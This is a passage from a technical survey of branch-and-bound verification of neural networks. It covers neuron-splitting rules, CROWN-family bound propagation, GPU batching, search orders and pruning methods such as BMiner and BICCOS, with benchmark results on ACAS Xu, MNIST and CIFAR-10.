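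Davis and colleagues left the lemmas out of α,β-CROWN because they consider the lemmas unsound with its CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. These methods choose the lower line for each ReLU according to its pre-activation bounds, so tightening those bounds can loosen the result, as in the earlier example of ReLU(x) on [−1.1, 1].

This reason implies only that a lemma may be useless. If each child's bound is valid, the smaller of the two bounds is valid for the parent, and the verifier can keep the old bound when that is better. So the lemmas should stay sound with any valid bounds, although they may tighten the bounds less.

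### Learned rules

A verifier can also learn from past choices which neuron to split. The first attempts used graph neural networks, which take the network under verification as a graph and predict which neuron strong branching would pick. Computing real strong-branching decisions is slow, but it happens only once, during training. Bunel and colleagues say this approach has had some success, but that its drawback is the amount of computation training takes. De Palma and colleagues found that FSB, which needs no training, is competitive with it. According to Davis and colleagues, such a model is also typically tied to the kind of data it was trained on. They suggest using it to draw up the shortlist for lookahead, where a poor prediction would do less damage.

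*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning in Marabou. The agent receives each unstable neuron's bounds and several existing scores, including BaBSR's, along with the node's depth, the number of splits so far and the number of neurons still open. It chooses a neuron and the phase to explore first. Once the subtree below a split is finished, the agent gets a penalty equal to the number of splits in that subtree divided by 2ᵏ − 1, the most splits that k open neurons could require.

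This penalty gives little guidance near the root. With 50 open neurons, 2ᵏ − 1 is about 10¹⁵, so the penalty is practically zero whether a subtree has ten splits or a million. That may be one reason training from scratch gave no improvement. Swisa and Katz instead had the agent first imitate existing heuristics and then improve on them by trial and error. Training took about two hours and used 5 per cent of the problems.

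They tested the agent on ACAS Xu, with an hour per problem. The safety problems cover four properties on all 45 networks, and the robustness problems cover many inputs on a single network. All rules used pseudo-impact for the first three levels of splits. The polarity rule in the table gives priority to neurons whose bounds lie evenly around zero.

| Rule | Safety: solved of 170 | Average time | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Average time |
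|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The largest reduction in time that Swisa and Katz report is 56 per cent, against pseudo-impact on the robustness problems. The agent took 10 per cent less time than polarity, the fastest fixed rule, on the safety problems and 6 per cent less on the robustness problems. On the safety problems it took more solver iterations than polarity and BaBSR did, so its shorter times there don't come from a shorter search.

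Compared with polarity, the agent saved about 3.7 hours in total on the safety problems and 17 hours on the robustness problems, which is more than the two hours it took to train. The savings per problem were small, so a user with only a handful of problems would lose time.

The results show transfer only between very similar networks. The agent trained on about ten safety problems, so it saw at most about ten of the 45 networks. It still did well on the rest, but all 45 have the same architecture and task. Swisa and Katz trained a separate agent for the robustness problems and leave transfer to networks with other architectures or input sizes for future work. BaBSR, FSB and DRG avoid this difficulty because they compute their scores from the bounds of the given network.

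## Tight bounds against fast bounds

A tighter bound makes every node take longer, whereas a better branching rule often adds little to the time per node. Running time is roughly N·t, where N is the number of nodes and t is the time per node, so a tighter bound shortens the run only if it divides N by more than it multiplies t.

In a binary tree where every node splits, a bound that takes r times as long to compute must prune about log₂ r levels earlier to break even. That is a little over three levels for a bound that takes ten times as long, and about ten levels for one that takes a thousand times as long.

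### Time per node on ACAS Xu

Bunel and colleagues measured the time per node on 20 of the ACAS Xu properties. The last column shows how many nodes each tool could visit at that rate within their two-hour limit.

| Method | Pre-activation bounds after a split | Time per node | Nodes in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | All recomputed with linear programs | 2.11 s | 3,400 |
| BaBSB | All recomputed with linear programs | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
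| reluBaB | All recomputed with linear programs | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| Reluplex | Tightened by its own rules | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| MIPplanet | Left to Gurobi | 0.017 s | 420,000 |
| Planet | Kept from the root | 0.0015 s | 4,800,000 |

The three slowest methods needed far fewer nodes than the others. BaBSB solved 98.4 per cent of the ACAS Xu properties within an hour each, and at its average speed it processes only about 2,000 nodes in that time.

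reluBaB splits as Planet does but takes about 1,100 times as long per node because it recomputes the bounds, so it has to prune about ten levels earlier to keep up. It solved far more properties than Planet, so on many of them it must have saved more than that. Trees for ACAS Xu are deep enough for such a saving, since the nested splits of Reluplex reached an average maximum depth of 47 on one property.

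The times also reflect the software, because Planet and Reluplex are C++ programs, while Bunel's group wrote their own methods in Python.

On image networks, reluBaB followed the same policy and solved none of the simple properties within 100 seconds. At about 0.17 seconds each, the linear programs for one subproblem of the smaller network could take almost seven minutes. The true figure is lower because programs for early layers are smaller, but reluBaB may not have finished even its first node. Planet spent little time per node and also solved none of these properties.

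### Which bounds to recompute

The bound on the output takes one linear program. Nearly all the time goes into the pre-activation bounds, which need up to two programs per neuron. Bunel and colleagues tried three policies, shown here with the number of programs for a network of six layers with 50 ReLUs each, the size of an ACAS Xu network:

| Bounds recomputed with linear programs | Methods | Programs per subproblem |
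|---|---|---|
| All layers | BaB, BaBSB, reluBaB | up to 601 |
| One layer | BaBSRL | up to 101 |
| None | BaBSR | 1 |

BaBSR and BaBSRL still update the remaining bounds after each split, but with fast methods. They take the better of interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's bound.

Each policy did best on at least one benchmark. Recomputing all the bounds did best on ACAS Xu, and recomputing none of them with linear programs did best on the image networks. On TwinStream, where neurons are highly correlated, BaBSRL beat both BaBSR, whose bounds are too loose there, and reluBaB, which spends too long on the other layers. Bunel and colleagues conclude that recomputing more bounds doesn't bring a proportional gain.

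The best way to use the solver depends on which bounds a method recomputes. When a method recomputes every bound, building a new Gurobi model for each subproblem, one layer at a time, was found to be faster. When a method needs only the final bound, it is faster to keep one model and edit its constraints.

In the conclusion of their 2020 paper, Bunel's group identify the linear programs as the main bottleneck and suggest that graphics processors might compute tight intermediate bounds quickly. Other groups soon adopted this approach.

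### CROWN's backward pass

A linear-programming solver is hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor. CROWN, a bound propagation method from 2018, replaces the solver with a sequence of matrix products:

1. Start at the output, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs h.
2. Replace each h with a line in its pre-activation z. An active neuron has h = z, and an inactive one has h = 0. For an unstable neuron with a negative coefficient, use the upper side of the triangle. For one with a positive coefficient, use h ≥ αz, where α is any slope between 0 and 1.
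3. Write z in terms of the previous layer's outputs h′, as z = Wh′ + b, and return to step 2.
4. At the input, minimise the resulting linear function over the box, which takes one sum.

If the row vector a holds the coefficients of one layer's outputs, the coefficients of the previous layer's outputs are aDW, where the diagonal matrix D holds the slopes from step 2. Training a network uses the same kind of products, which graphics processors compute very quickly.

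The network g from the section on phase splits shows what a pass does. It is

g = 0.4 + ReLU(t + 0.5) − ReLU(t), where t = x1 − x2 lies in [−2, 2].

The shifted neuron has coefficient 1, so step 2 replaces it with α(t + 0.5). The plain neuron has coefficient −1, so its replacement is the upper side t/2 + 1. Together they give

g ≥ 0.4 + α(t + 0.5) − t/2 − 1 = −0.6 + α/2 + (α − 1/2)t.

The shifted neuron has bounds −1.5 and 2.5, so the common rule for choosing the lower side, described in the section on input splits, sets α = 1 and gives a bound of −1.1. The linear program gives −0.35, so the fast pass's bound is looser by 0.75.

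The pass also needs l and u for every unstable neuron. The verifier finds l by running the same procedure with z in place of the output, and u by running it with −z. Recomputing all the bounds of an ACAS Xu network therefore takes up to 600 shorter passes, compared with one for the output, which is why Wang and colleagues don't recompute them after every split.

### Adjustable slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can use the one that gives the tightest bound. For g, the minimum over t is −1.6 + 2.5α when α is at most 0.5 and 0.4 − 1.5α when it is larger. This minimum is largest at α = 0.5, where it equals the linear program's value of −0.35.

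A real network has at least one slope per unstable neuron. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) improve all the slopes together by gradient ascent, using the automatic differentiation built into machine-learning libraries. The verifier can stop this method, later called α-CROWN, after any number of steps because every intermediate result is a valid bound. Xu and colleagues report that the method can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

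### Multipliers for phase constraints

The pass above ignores the constraint that a phase split adds. In the child of g where the shifted neuron is active, it gives

g ≥ 0.4 + (t + 0.5) − (t/2 + 1) = −0.1 + t/2.

Over the whole square this falls to −1.1, at t = −2, although the child contains only inputs with t ≥ −0.5.

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, restores the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that sets the weight of the constraint. Everywhere in the child t + 0.5 is at least 0, so subtracting β(t + 0.5) can only lower the function:

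g ≥ −0.1 + t/2 − β(t + 0.5) = −0.1 − β/2 + (1/2 − β)t.

At β = 1/2 the term in t disappears and the bound is −0.35, the same value the linear program gives for this child with the old pre-activation bounds.

The general derivation has the same two steps. For a subproblem with z ≥ 0,

min { f(x) : x in C, z ≥ 0 } ≥ min { f(x) − βz : x in C, z ≥ 0 } ≥ min { f(x) − βz : x in C }.

For any β ≥ 0, the verifier can subtract βz from the objective on the subproblem z ≥ 0 and then drop the constraint. The resulting minimum is still a valid lower bound, because βz is never negative on the subproblem and dropping a constraint cannot raise a minimum. For z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead. Since every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, the verifier can search for the β that gives the highest one.

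In the backward pass, each multiplier changes one coefficient. The product aDW becomes (aD + βS)W, where β is now the row of multipliers and S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each neuron split as active, +1 for each neuron split as inactive and 0 for the rest. When all multipliers are zero, the method is plain CROWN.

The multipliers can also show that a subproblem is contradictory. In the leaf of g where the shifted neuron is inactive and the plain neuron is active, t must satisfy both t ≤ −0.5 and t ≥ 0. The output formula there is 0.4 − t. Adding β₁(t + 0.5) and subtracting β₂t, with β₂ = β₁ − 1, cancels every term in t and leaves a lower bound of 0.4 + β₁/2. At β₁ = 10 this bound is 5.4, although g never exceeds 0.9 on the square, and the bound keeps growing with β₁.

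### Matching the linear program and beating it

Wang and colleagues prove that, with the best α and β and fixed intermediate bounds, β-CROWN gives the exact optimum of the linear program. A linear program has a dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to each constraint, and the two problems have the same optimal value. Each β is the multiplier of a phase constraint. Each α is the share of a neuron's dual weight placed on h ≥ z rather than h ≥ 0. For g at the root, the best choice splits the weight equally between the two, so α = 1/2 is optimal.

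This equality holds for the best multipliers, and gradient ascent may stop short of them. Wang and colleagues take only 20 steps per batch of subproblems in their experiments, so the computed bound is usually a little below the optimum. However, gradient ascent can improve l and u at the same time as the output bound, because in bound propagation l and u are themselves the results of backward passes with their own slopes and multipliers. The linear program has to keep l and u fixed, because treating them as variables would make its triangle constraints nonlinear.

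Suppose g has its plain neuron one layer later, with an always-active neuron carrying t forward. In the child where the shifted neuron is active, the pass for the plain neuron's lower bound minimises t − β′(t + 0.5). At β′ = 1 this is −0.5, which replaces the old bound of −2. The upper side of the plain neuron's triangle becomes 0.8(t + 0.5), so

g ≥ 0.4 + (t + 0.5) − 0.8(t + 0.5) − β(t + 0.5),

and at β = 0.2 the bound is 0.4, the true minimum. The linear program with the old bounds stays at −0.35.

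This comparison covers only a linear program that takes its intermediate bounds from elsewhere. A method that recomputes them with optimal linear programs, as reluBaB does, also reaches 0.4 here, and in general its bounds are at least as tight as those of joint optimisation under the same constraints. Xu and colleagues show the same relationship on a real network. The optimised bound starts far below the first linear program's bound and soon overtakes it, but a new linear program that uses the optimised intermediate bounds gives a slightly tighter bound still.

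Wang and colleagues measured how much the intermediate bounds matter. For one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network, the table gives the share of 200 test images for which each method proved robustness and the average time per image. Only the last method uses branching.

| Method | MNIST CNN-A | Time | CIFAR-10 CNN-B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 0.1 s | 21.5% | 0.5 s |
| CROWN, slopes and intermediate bounds optimised | 14.0% | 2.7 s | 21.5% | 5.5 s |
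| Linear program, bounds from CROWN | 3.5% | 22 s | 21.5% | 941 s |
| Linear program, optimised bounds | 14.0% | 40 s | 21.5% | 977 s |
| β-CROWN with branching | 70.5% | 21 s | 46.5% | 32 s |

On the MNIST network, better intermediate bounds raised the share of cases the linear program proved from 3.5 to 14 per cent, but gradient ascent alone reached the same share in a fifteenth of the time. On the CIFAR network, the linear program took almost 1,900 times as long as plain CROWN and proved no more cases. Branching helped far more than any of these refinements on both networks.

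Joint optimisation can take more time than it saves. A network with L layers of d neurons has on the order of L²d² slopes and multipliers for the intermediate bounds. Wang and colleagues let the neurons of a layer share them, which reduces the number to the order of L²d. On the CIFAR-10 network Deep, joint optimisation reduced the average tree from about 100 branches to 41 but raised the average time from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds. On the harder network Base, it reduced the average time from 140 to 118 seconds.

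### Batches on a graphics processor

Backward passes for different subproblems use the same weights, so a GPU can run many of them at once. A verifier can fill a batch of n by splitting n/2 open subproblems once each, or by splitting one subproblem on several neurons to get n descendants after log₂ n levels.

Xu and colleagues used batches of 400 subproblems on Base and 200 on two other CIFAR-10 networks, Wide and Deep. Their verifier chooses neurons with the BaBSR score, so a comparison with the original BaBSR, which solves linear programs, mainly tests the bounding step. Neither tool timed out on the easy and medium properties of Base:

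| Properties | Bounding method | Branches | Time per branch | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Linear programs | 585 | 0.89 s | 522.5 s |
| Easy | Bound propagation | 2,589 | 0.0046 s | 11.9 s |
| Medium | Linear programs | 1,471 | 0.91 s | 1,335.4 s |
| Medium | Bound propagation | 9,233 | 0.0046 s | 42.0 s |

Bound propagation without the phase constraints needed four to six times as many branches, but each branch took about 1/200 as long, so total time fell by a factor of 44 on the easy properties and 32 on the medium ones. The share of properties that timed out after an hour fell from 35.2 to 13.0 per cent on the hard Base properties, from 50.3 to 8.5 per cent on Wide, and from 54.0 to 1.6 per cent on Deep.

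A year later, Wang and colleagues added the multipliers and used batches of 1,024 on the same networks. They tested 100 properties per network, again with a limit of one hour, and took the results of the earlier tools from those tools' authors:

| Method | Base: time | Timeouts | Wide: time | Timeouts | Deep: time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, linear programs | 2,368 s | 36% | 2,871 s | 49% | 2,751 s | 39% |
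| Xu and colleagues | 695 s | 17% | 496 s | 9% | 106 s | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR score | 226 s | 6% | 118 s | 3% | 6.1 s | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 3% | 78 s | 2% | 5.7 s | 0% |

These figures are now dated, but they explain why the best tools in recent competitions bound subproblems this way. They also overstate what the graphics processor alone contributed. When Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN with FSB on a single CPU core, it averaged 249 seconds on Base, still much faster than Xu and colleagues' verifier on a graphics processor. On Deep, where both processors needed the same 41 branches on average, the CPU took 47 seconds and the graphics processor took 5.7.

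On Base, the processor averaged 26 times as many branches as the CPU in less than half the time, so each branch took about a 56th as long. But it solved only one more of the 100 properties. In a tree where every node splits, a 56-fold speedup adds fewer than six levels, so a property that needs twenty more remains unsolved. Branch counts from runs with timeouts are also a poor measure of tightness, since a faster machine visits more nodes before the time limit.

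Memory limits the gain from batching on larger networks. On a processor with 24 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues could use batches of up to 4,096 on small convolutional networks, but only 10 on a larger CIFAR-10 network and 8 on a residual network, which has connections that skip layers.

### Constraints on several neurons at once

α-CROWN and β-CROWN can still lose precision because they relax each neuron separately. The running example f = c + x1 − h1 − h2 loses one unit at the root for this reason. The two triangles allow h1 + h2 to reach x1 + 2, although the real sum is x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|), which is at most x1 + 1. Adding the constraint

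h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

gives f ≥ c + x1 − (x1 + 1) = c − 1, the exact minimum. For any c between 1 and 2, one node then replaces the seven-node tree of phase splits.

The verifier handles such a constraint in bound propagation the same way as a phase constraint, by adding γ(h1 + h2 − x1 − 1) to f with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. At γ = 1 both ReLU outputs cancel, so the pass has no ReLUs left to relax. GCP-CROWN, a successor to β-CROWN, allows such multipliers for arbitrary linear cuts, including cuts that a MILP solver finds. MN-BaB adds constraints on small groups of neurons inside branch and bound. Each constraint adds one multiplier to optimise and some arithmetic to every pass, but it can let the verifier prune subproblems that no choice of α and β would settle.

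The hard part is finding good constraints. Here, showing that the constant 1 is valid means minimising x1 − h1 − h2 exactly, which is the original problem with c = 0. In a large network, finding a constraint on a pair of neurons is a much smaller problem than verifying the whole network, and every subproblem can reuse the constraint. But a group of k unstable neurons has up to 2ᵏ phase patterns, so the groups must stay small. Bunel and colleagues place the triangle relaxation at the lowest level of a hierarchy of relaxations from integer programming. They suggest improving verifiers by using the higher levels, which constrain groups of ReLUs jointly.

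Comparing Active Set, a verifier from De Palma's group, with an earlier verifier that solves the triangle relaxation gives a measure of the tradeoff between tight and fast bounds. Active Set uses the stronger single-neuron relaxation mentioned earlier, which can have exponentially many constraints, but keeps only a small, changing set of them. Both verifiers run on a graphics processor and use the BaBSR score, and Wang and colleagues list their results side by side.

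| Network | Branches: triangle | Tighter | Time per branch: triangle | Tighter | Total: triangle | Tighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 195,480 | 12,005 | 4.1 ms | 32 ms | 808 s | 382 s |
| Wide | 74,203 | 2,233 | 6.8 ms | 74 ms | 506 s | 166 s |
| Deep | 12,723 | 2,492 | 21 ms | 76 ms | 266 s | 190 s |

The tighter relaxation took 4 to 11 times as long per branch but reduced the number of branches by a factor of 5 to 33, and it was faster overall on every network. The triangle version timed out more often, which cut its branch counts short, so the real reduction in branches may be larger.

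Yet β-CROWN with the same branching score beat both. On Base it averaged 226 seconds, with about 510,000 branches at 0.44 milliseconds each. Wang and colleagues argue that in most settings the tighter relaxation's extra computation and the difficulty of implementing it efficiently offset its benefits. Their comparison involves different code and possibly different machines, so it doesn't establish that the looser relaxation would be the better choice in equally good software.

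Tight relaxations without branching did worse still. On the MNIST network CNN-A, PRIMA, which constrains several neurons together, proved robustness for 44.5 per cent of images in 136 seconds each, while β-CROWN with branching proved it for 70.5 per cent in 21 seconds each. SDP-FO, which uses a semidefinite relaxation (constraining a whole matrix of products between neurons), reached 43.4 per cent and took more than 20 hours per image. On a CIFAR-10 residual network, however, PRIMA and β-CROWN both proved 24.8 per cent in under two seconds per image. This was the highest possible result, because an attack had already found adversarial examples for all the other images.

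### When a tighter bound pays

Suppose the fast bound has just failed on a subproblem. Let t be the time for a fast bound and T the time for a tight one. If the verifier splits, it will need M more nodes before fast bounds settle everything below. If the tight bound would settle the subproblem with probability q, trying it saves q·M·t on average and takes T. It pays when

q·M > T/t.

For the linear programs and propagated bounds in the table for Base, T/t is about 200. Even with q = 1/2, the subtree must contain more than 400 nodes to justify one linear program. Few subtrees near the bottom of the tree are that large. Near the root, M is large, but q is often close to zero because many neurons are still unstable. The tight bound is most useful in between, on subproblems that it can barely settle and that would otherwise have large subtrees.

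Xu and colleagues come close to following this rule. Their verifier uses linear programs only when propagation is stuck or 12,000 subproblems are open. If a linear program settles a subproblem, the verifier tries its parent next, since settling the parent removes everything below it. Each step up the tree raises M while T stays about the same.

It makes sense to spend more time on bounds at the root, because every subproblem inherits the result. A better intermediate bound or a valid cut computed once there can tighten the bound at every node. On four small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80 per cent of the time budget computing intermediate bounds with mixed integer programs before branching. They found this helpful, although the same programs would have been far too slow to repeat at every node. They report that mixed integer programming does not scale beyond such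 small networks, so on larger ones they optimise the intermediate bounds by gradient ascent.

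## The order of the search and the pruning of subproblems

Besides a splitting rule and a bounding method, a verifier needs a rule for choosing which open subproblem to process next and a rule for whether the result on one subproblem affects how it handles the others. In the decision version of branch and bound, a finished subproblem affects the others only when it yields a counterexample, which ends the search.

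### Search orders

Best-first search takes the open subproblem with the lowest bound, as Bunel's group did. Breadth-first search takes the oldest one, so it finishes each level of the tree before starting the next. Depth-first search takes the newest, so it follows one path down until it can prune and then returns to the most recent unexplored sibling.

The search orders need very different amounts of memory. If every path in a tree has 20 splits, breadth-first search holds up to 1,048,576 open subproblems at once, while depth-first search holds at most 21. Best-first search can fall anywhere between them.

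Verifiers on graphics processors apply the same rules to batches, taking the n subproblems with the lowest bounds, the n oldest or the n newest. With a batch size of 1,024, all three orders are identical until more than 1,024 subproblems are open, because every batch before then contains all of them.

### True properties and false ones

For a true property, the search order usually makes no difference to the amount of work. If the bound and the choice of split depend only on the splits that led to a subproblem, the decision version processes a subproblem exactly when it has processed the parent and failed to prune it. This condition does not depend on the order, so every order builds the same tree. At c = 1.1, the running example takes seven nodes with phase splits and 55 with input splits, in any order. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*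 makes the same point about β-CROWN and adds that depth-first search has a slight advantage in memory access.

The order of the search can change which subproblems are processed if the verifier uses the results of earlier splits to choose later ones. Marabou's pseudo-impact rule, for example, picks neurons by how much earlier splits on them helped. The order also matters in the optimisation version, which prunes against the smallest output found so far. Best-first search never processes a subproblem whose bound exceeds the true minimum, because the open subproblem containing the minimiser always has a bound at or below that minimum and so comes first. Other orders may process such subproblems before they find an output small enough to prune them.

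When a property is false, the search ends at the first counterexample, so the order of the search can greatly affect the running time. Suppose a verifier needs 100,000 bounds to prove the property on the left half of a tree but finds a counterexample immediately on the right half. If each bound requires a linear program that takes 0.9 seconds, a depth-first search takes 25 hours if it starts on the left and a few seconds if it starts on the right.

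### Where counterexamples come from

Any input x in C with f(x) ≤ 0 ends the search, even if it lies outside the subproblem that led the verifier to it.

Random sampling is the simplest way to look for counterexamples. At c = 0.9 they fill 19 per cent of the square in the running example, so 20 random samples miss them all with probability 1.5 per cent. At c = 0.99 they fill 2 per cent, and 20 samples miss them two times out of three. Sampling gets much worse when the counterexamples occupy only a corner of a region with many inputs. If every input must be in the top 5 per cent of its range, one sample in 400 is a counterexample with two inputs, and one in 3.2 million with five.

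An attack follows the gradient of f downhill. Starting from (0.3, 0.1) at c = 0.9, where f = 0.9 − x1, three steps of 0.25 to the right reach the edge of the square, where f = −0.1. Attacks can get stuck in a local minimum, but they are fast enough to run before any branching.

Testing the relaxation's minimiser as a candidate counterexample takes almost no extra computation, because the bounding step has already found it. The minimiser becomes a more reliable candidate as the search goes deeper and the relaxation gets tighter. When a linear program is solved over a leaf with every phase fixed, its minimiser is a counterexample if the leaf contains one.

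In practice, most counterexamples can be found without a search tree. In the 2026 competition's main track, SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN without splitting anything. A good search order can therefore help mainly with false properties for which an attack finds no counterexample.

### Ordering by the likelihood of a counterexample

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* presents Oliva, a tool that first processes the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. In the paper's small example, the root has a bound of −2.1 and its children have bounds of −1.8 and −2. Breadth-first search finds a counterexample after computing seven bounds, while Oliva splits the child with the bound of −2 first and finds one after five.

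Oliva gives an open subproblem with lower bound p the score

s = λ·depth/K + (1 − λ)·p/p_min,

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p_min is presumably the lowest bound found so far, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A lower bound suggests that the outputs violate the property by more. Greater depth means less relaxation error, so a negative bound there is more likely to be genuine.

A low bound can also come from a loose relaxation. At c = 1.2 the running example has a bound of −0.8, although the property holds. The function 0.9 + x1 has a higher bound of −0.1, but it has a counterexample at x1 = −1. If both were open subproblems in one tree, best-first search would process all seven nodes of the running example before it reached the subproblem with the counterexample.

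The depth term should correct for this, but it is tiny at the default λ = 0.5. In a network with 3,172 ReLUs, a subproblem at depth 20 gets about 0.003 from its depth and up to 0.5 from its bound. The default rule is therefore close to plain best-first search, which Bunel's group already used, although the paper treats a first-come-first-served queue as the classic method. Across values of λ from 0 to 1 on 25 problems, the average speed-up over that queue stayed between 3.39 and 4.69. Even λ = 1, which ignores the bounds and always picks the deepest subproblem, did fairly well, so much of the gain may come from abandoning breadth-first order.

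A greedy search can spend a long time in the wrong part of the tree. A second version of Oliva borrows from simulated annealing, a randomised search that accepts worse choices often at first and rarely later. It walks down from the root and, at each split, compares the best scores found below the two children. It picks a child at random with probability exp(−difference/T) and otherwise takes the better one. The temperature T starts at 1 and shrinks by 1 per cent each iteration. If the scores are 0.5 and 0.4, the walk takes the worse child 45 per cent of the time at the start and about 6.5 per cent of the time after 300 iterations.

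The experiments covered 690 robustness problems that a single relaxation could not settle, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Oliva and the queue used the same linear-programming bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Network | Problems | Queue | α,β-CROWN | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 95 | 99 |
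| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 131 | 112 |

The greedy version was up to 81 times as fast as the queue, but its median speed-up was 2.2, and on one problem it took about 50 times as long. On true properties both versions took about as long as the queue, as expected from the argument about identical trees. The additional problems that Oliva solved must therefore be mostly false properties, and the problem that took the greedy version about 50 times as long is almost certainly one too.

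The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative because the two tools compute bounds differently and the experiments ran on an eight-core machine with no graphics processor listed. A later test by an overlapping group, reported in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), was less favorable to Oliva. On 500 problems, Oliva refuted 44 properties and α,β-CROWN only 7, but α,β-CROWN proved 364 to Oliva's 284 and solved more problems in total.

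### Skipping subproblems that will fail

When the property is true, the search order can't shrink the tree, but a verifier doesn't have to bound every node in it. The proof consists of the positive bounds at the leaves. A binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 other nodes, and none of the bounds computed there was positive.

Along any path down the tree, the bound usually rises until it becomes positive. Ren and colleagues, who developed the tool BMiner, call the depth where this happens the verdict boundary. Ordinary branch and bound tests every depth on the way there, whereas BMiner fixes several neurons at once to try to skip the intermediate nodes.

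The simpler version of BMiner tests depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until a bound is positive, then uses binary search to find the depth where the bound turns positive. If that depth is 20, it computes 11 bounds instead of 21. It then adds one subproblem for each split on the path, keeping the earlier phases and reversing the phase at that split. These subproblems and the verified node together cover the whole starting subproblem, so the method is sound even when the verified node is deeper than necessary.

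A second version predicts the boundary by assuming that the bound rises at a constant rate with depth. If the root has a bound of −2 and the node at depth 4 has −1, it predicts depth 8. Each new bound corrects the estimate.

Both versions need bounds that rise steadily, but α,β-CROWN's bounds sometimes fall after a split. Ren and colleagues found that on four of their five networks, the bound never fell along at least 97 per cent of paths. On the fifth, an MNIST network with four layers, the share was 72 per cent, but the bound fell in only 3.4 per cent of individual steps.

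The version with doubling steps reduced the average time by about 4 per cent compared with α,β-CROWN. The version with predictions reduced it by 17 to 29 per cent, depending on the network, and proved 373 properties instead of 364. On single problems, its results ranged from a reduction of 44.7 per cent to an increase of 16.7 per cent, which happened when a prediction overshot.

Skipping can't achieve much more than this, because even a perfect predictor must bound all L leaves, which are just over half of the 2L − 1 nodes. BMiner also has to choose all the neurons for a jump using the scores at the node where the jump starts, whereas an ordinary search can choose again after every split.

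### Contradictory phases and learned clauses

A verifier can also prune a subproblem whose phases contradict each other. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give a quick test for a single constraint. If the constraint is a·x + b ≤ 0 and the box has centre m and half-widths r, the subproblem is empty whenever

a·m + b − Σ |aᵢ|rᵢ > 0,

because the left side is the smallest value that the constraint's function takes on the box.

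This test misses contradictions between two constraints, such as t ≤ −0.5 and t ≥ 0 in the empty leaf of g, where t = x1 − x2. Applying the constraints in turn to shrink the box exposes the contradiction. The constraint t ≤ −0.5 reduces the square to x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≥ −0.5, and t ≥ 0 then cuts both ranges to [−0.5, 0.5]. Applying each constraint once more leaves only the origin, and applying t ≤ −0.5 again leaves nothing.

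An SMT-style solver records such a contradiction as a conflict clause, which here states that the shifted neuron is active or the plain one is inactive. Whenever a later subproblem fixes the plain neuron as active, the solver fixes the shifted one as active too, without computing a bound. This saves little in a small tree, but if a search splits ten other neurons first, the same contradiction can appear in up to 1,024 branches. Branch and bound without conflict clauses has to find it in each of them, while a solver that records the clause has to find it only once.

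Short clauses are the most useful because a clause that forbids a combination of k phases removes one in 2ᵏ phase patterns. A solver therefore prunes more when it leaves out every phase that did not cause the conflict.

The same technique works on subproblems that contain inputs but have a positive lower bound. Such a subproblem cannot contain a counterexample, so the search for one can skip its combination of phases everywhere.

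### Cuts from verified subproblems

A clause does nothing in a subproblem until all but one of its neurons have the forbidden phases. BICCOS, the method from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turns verified subproblems into linear constraints instead, which can tighten a relaxation even while their neurons are undecided. Let δ be the variable from the MILP encoding that is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If the verifier has pruned a subproblem with active neurons A and inactive neurons B, it adds the cut

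Σ_A δ − Σ_B δ ≤ |A| − 1.

For example, the cut for a subproblem with two active neurons is δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. Unlike the cutting planes in earlier sections, these cuts exclude real behaviours of the network, but only those that the verifier has already proved safe.

The original cuts do not help within the tree that produced them, because every other open subproblem differs from the pruned one in at least one phase and so already satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut by dropping some of the splits and checking that the bound is still positive.

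The network r from the section on choosing neurons shows what this can save. At c = 1.7, strong branching splits the third neuron first and needs 15 nodes, because both halves repeat the same seven-node tree for the first two neurons. Suppose the search has finished the half where the third neuron is active. Its four leaves stay verified without the third neuron's split, since their bound is still 0.6, so their cuts involve only δ1 and δ2 and also apply to the other half. Adding the cuts δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 and δ1 − δ2 ≤ 0 gives δ1 ≤ 1/2, so δ1 must be 0, but the other two cuts force it to be 1. The other half therefore contains no counterexample, and the tree has nine nodes. Checking the four leaves without the third neuron's split takes four more bounds, for a total of 13.

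BICCOS would probably miss this saving. It keeps the splits whose multipliers are positive. Like strong branching, it ranks the rest only by their immediate effect on the bound, and it drops the lower half. At a leaf of r, the first neuron's split had raised the bound by 0 and the third neuron's by 0.1, so BICCOS drops the first neuron. The check then fails with a bound of −0.3.

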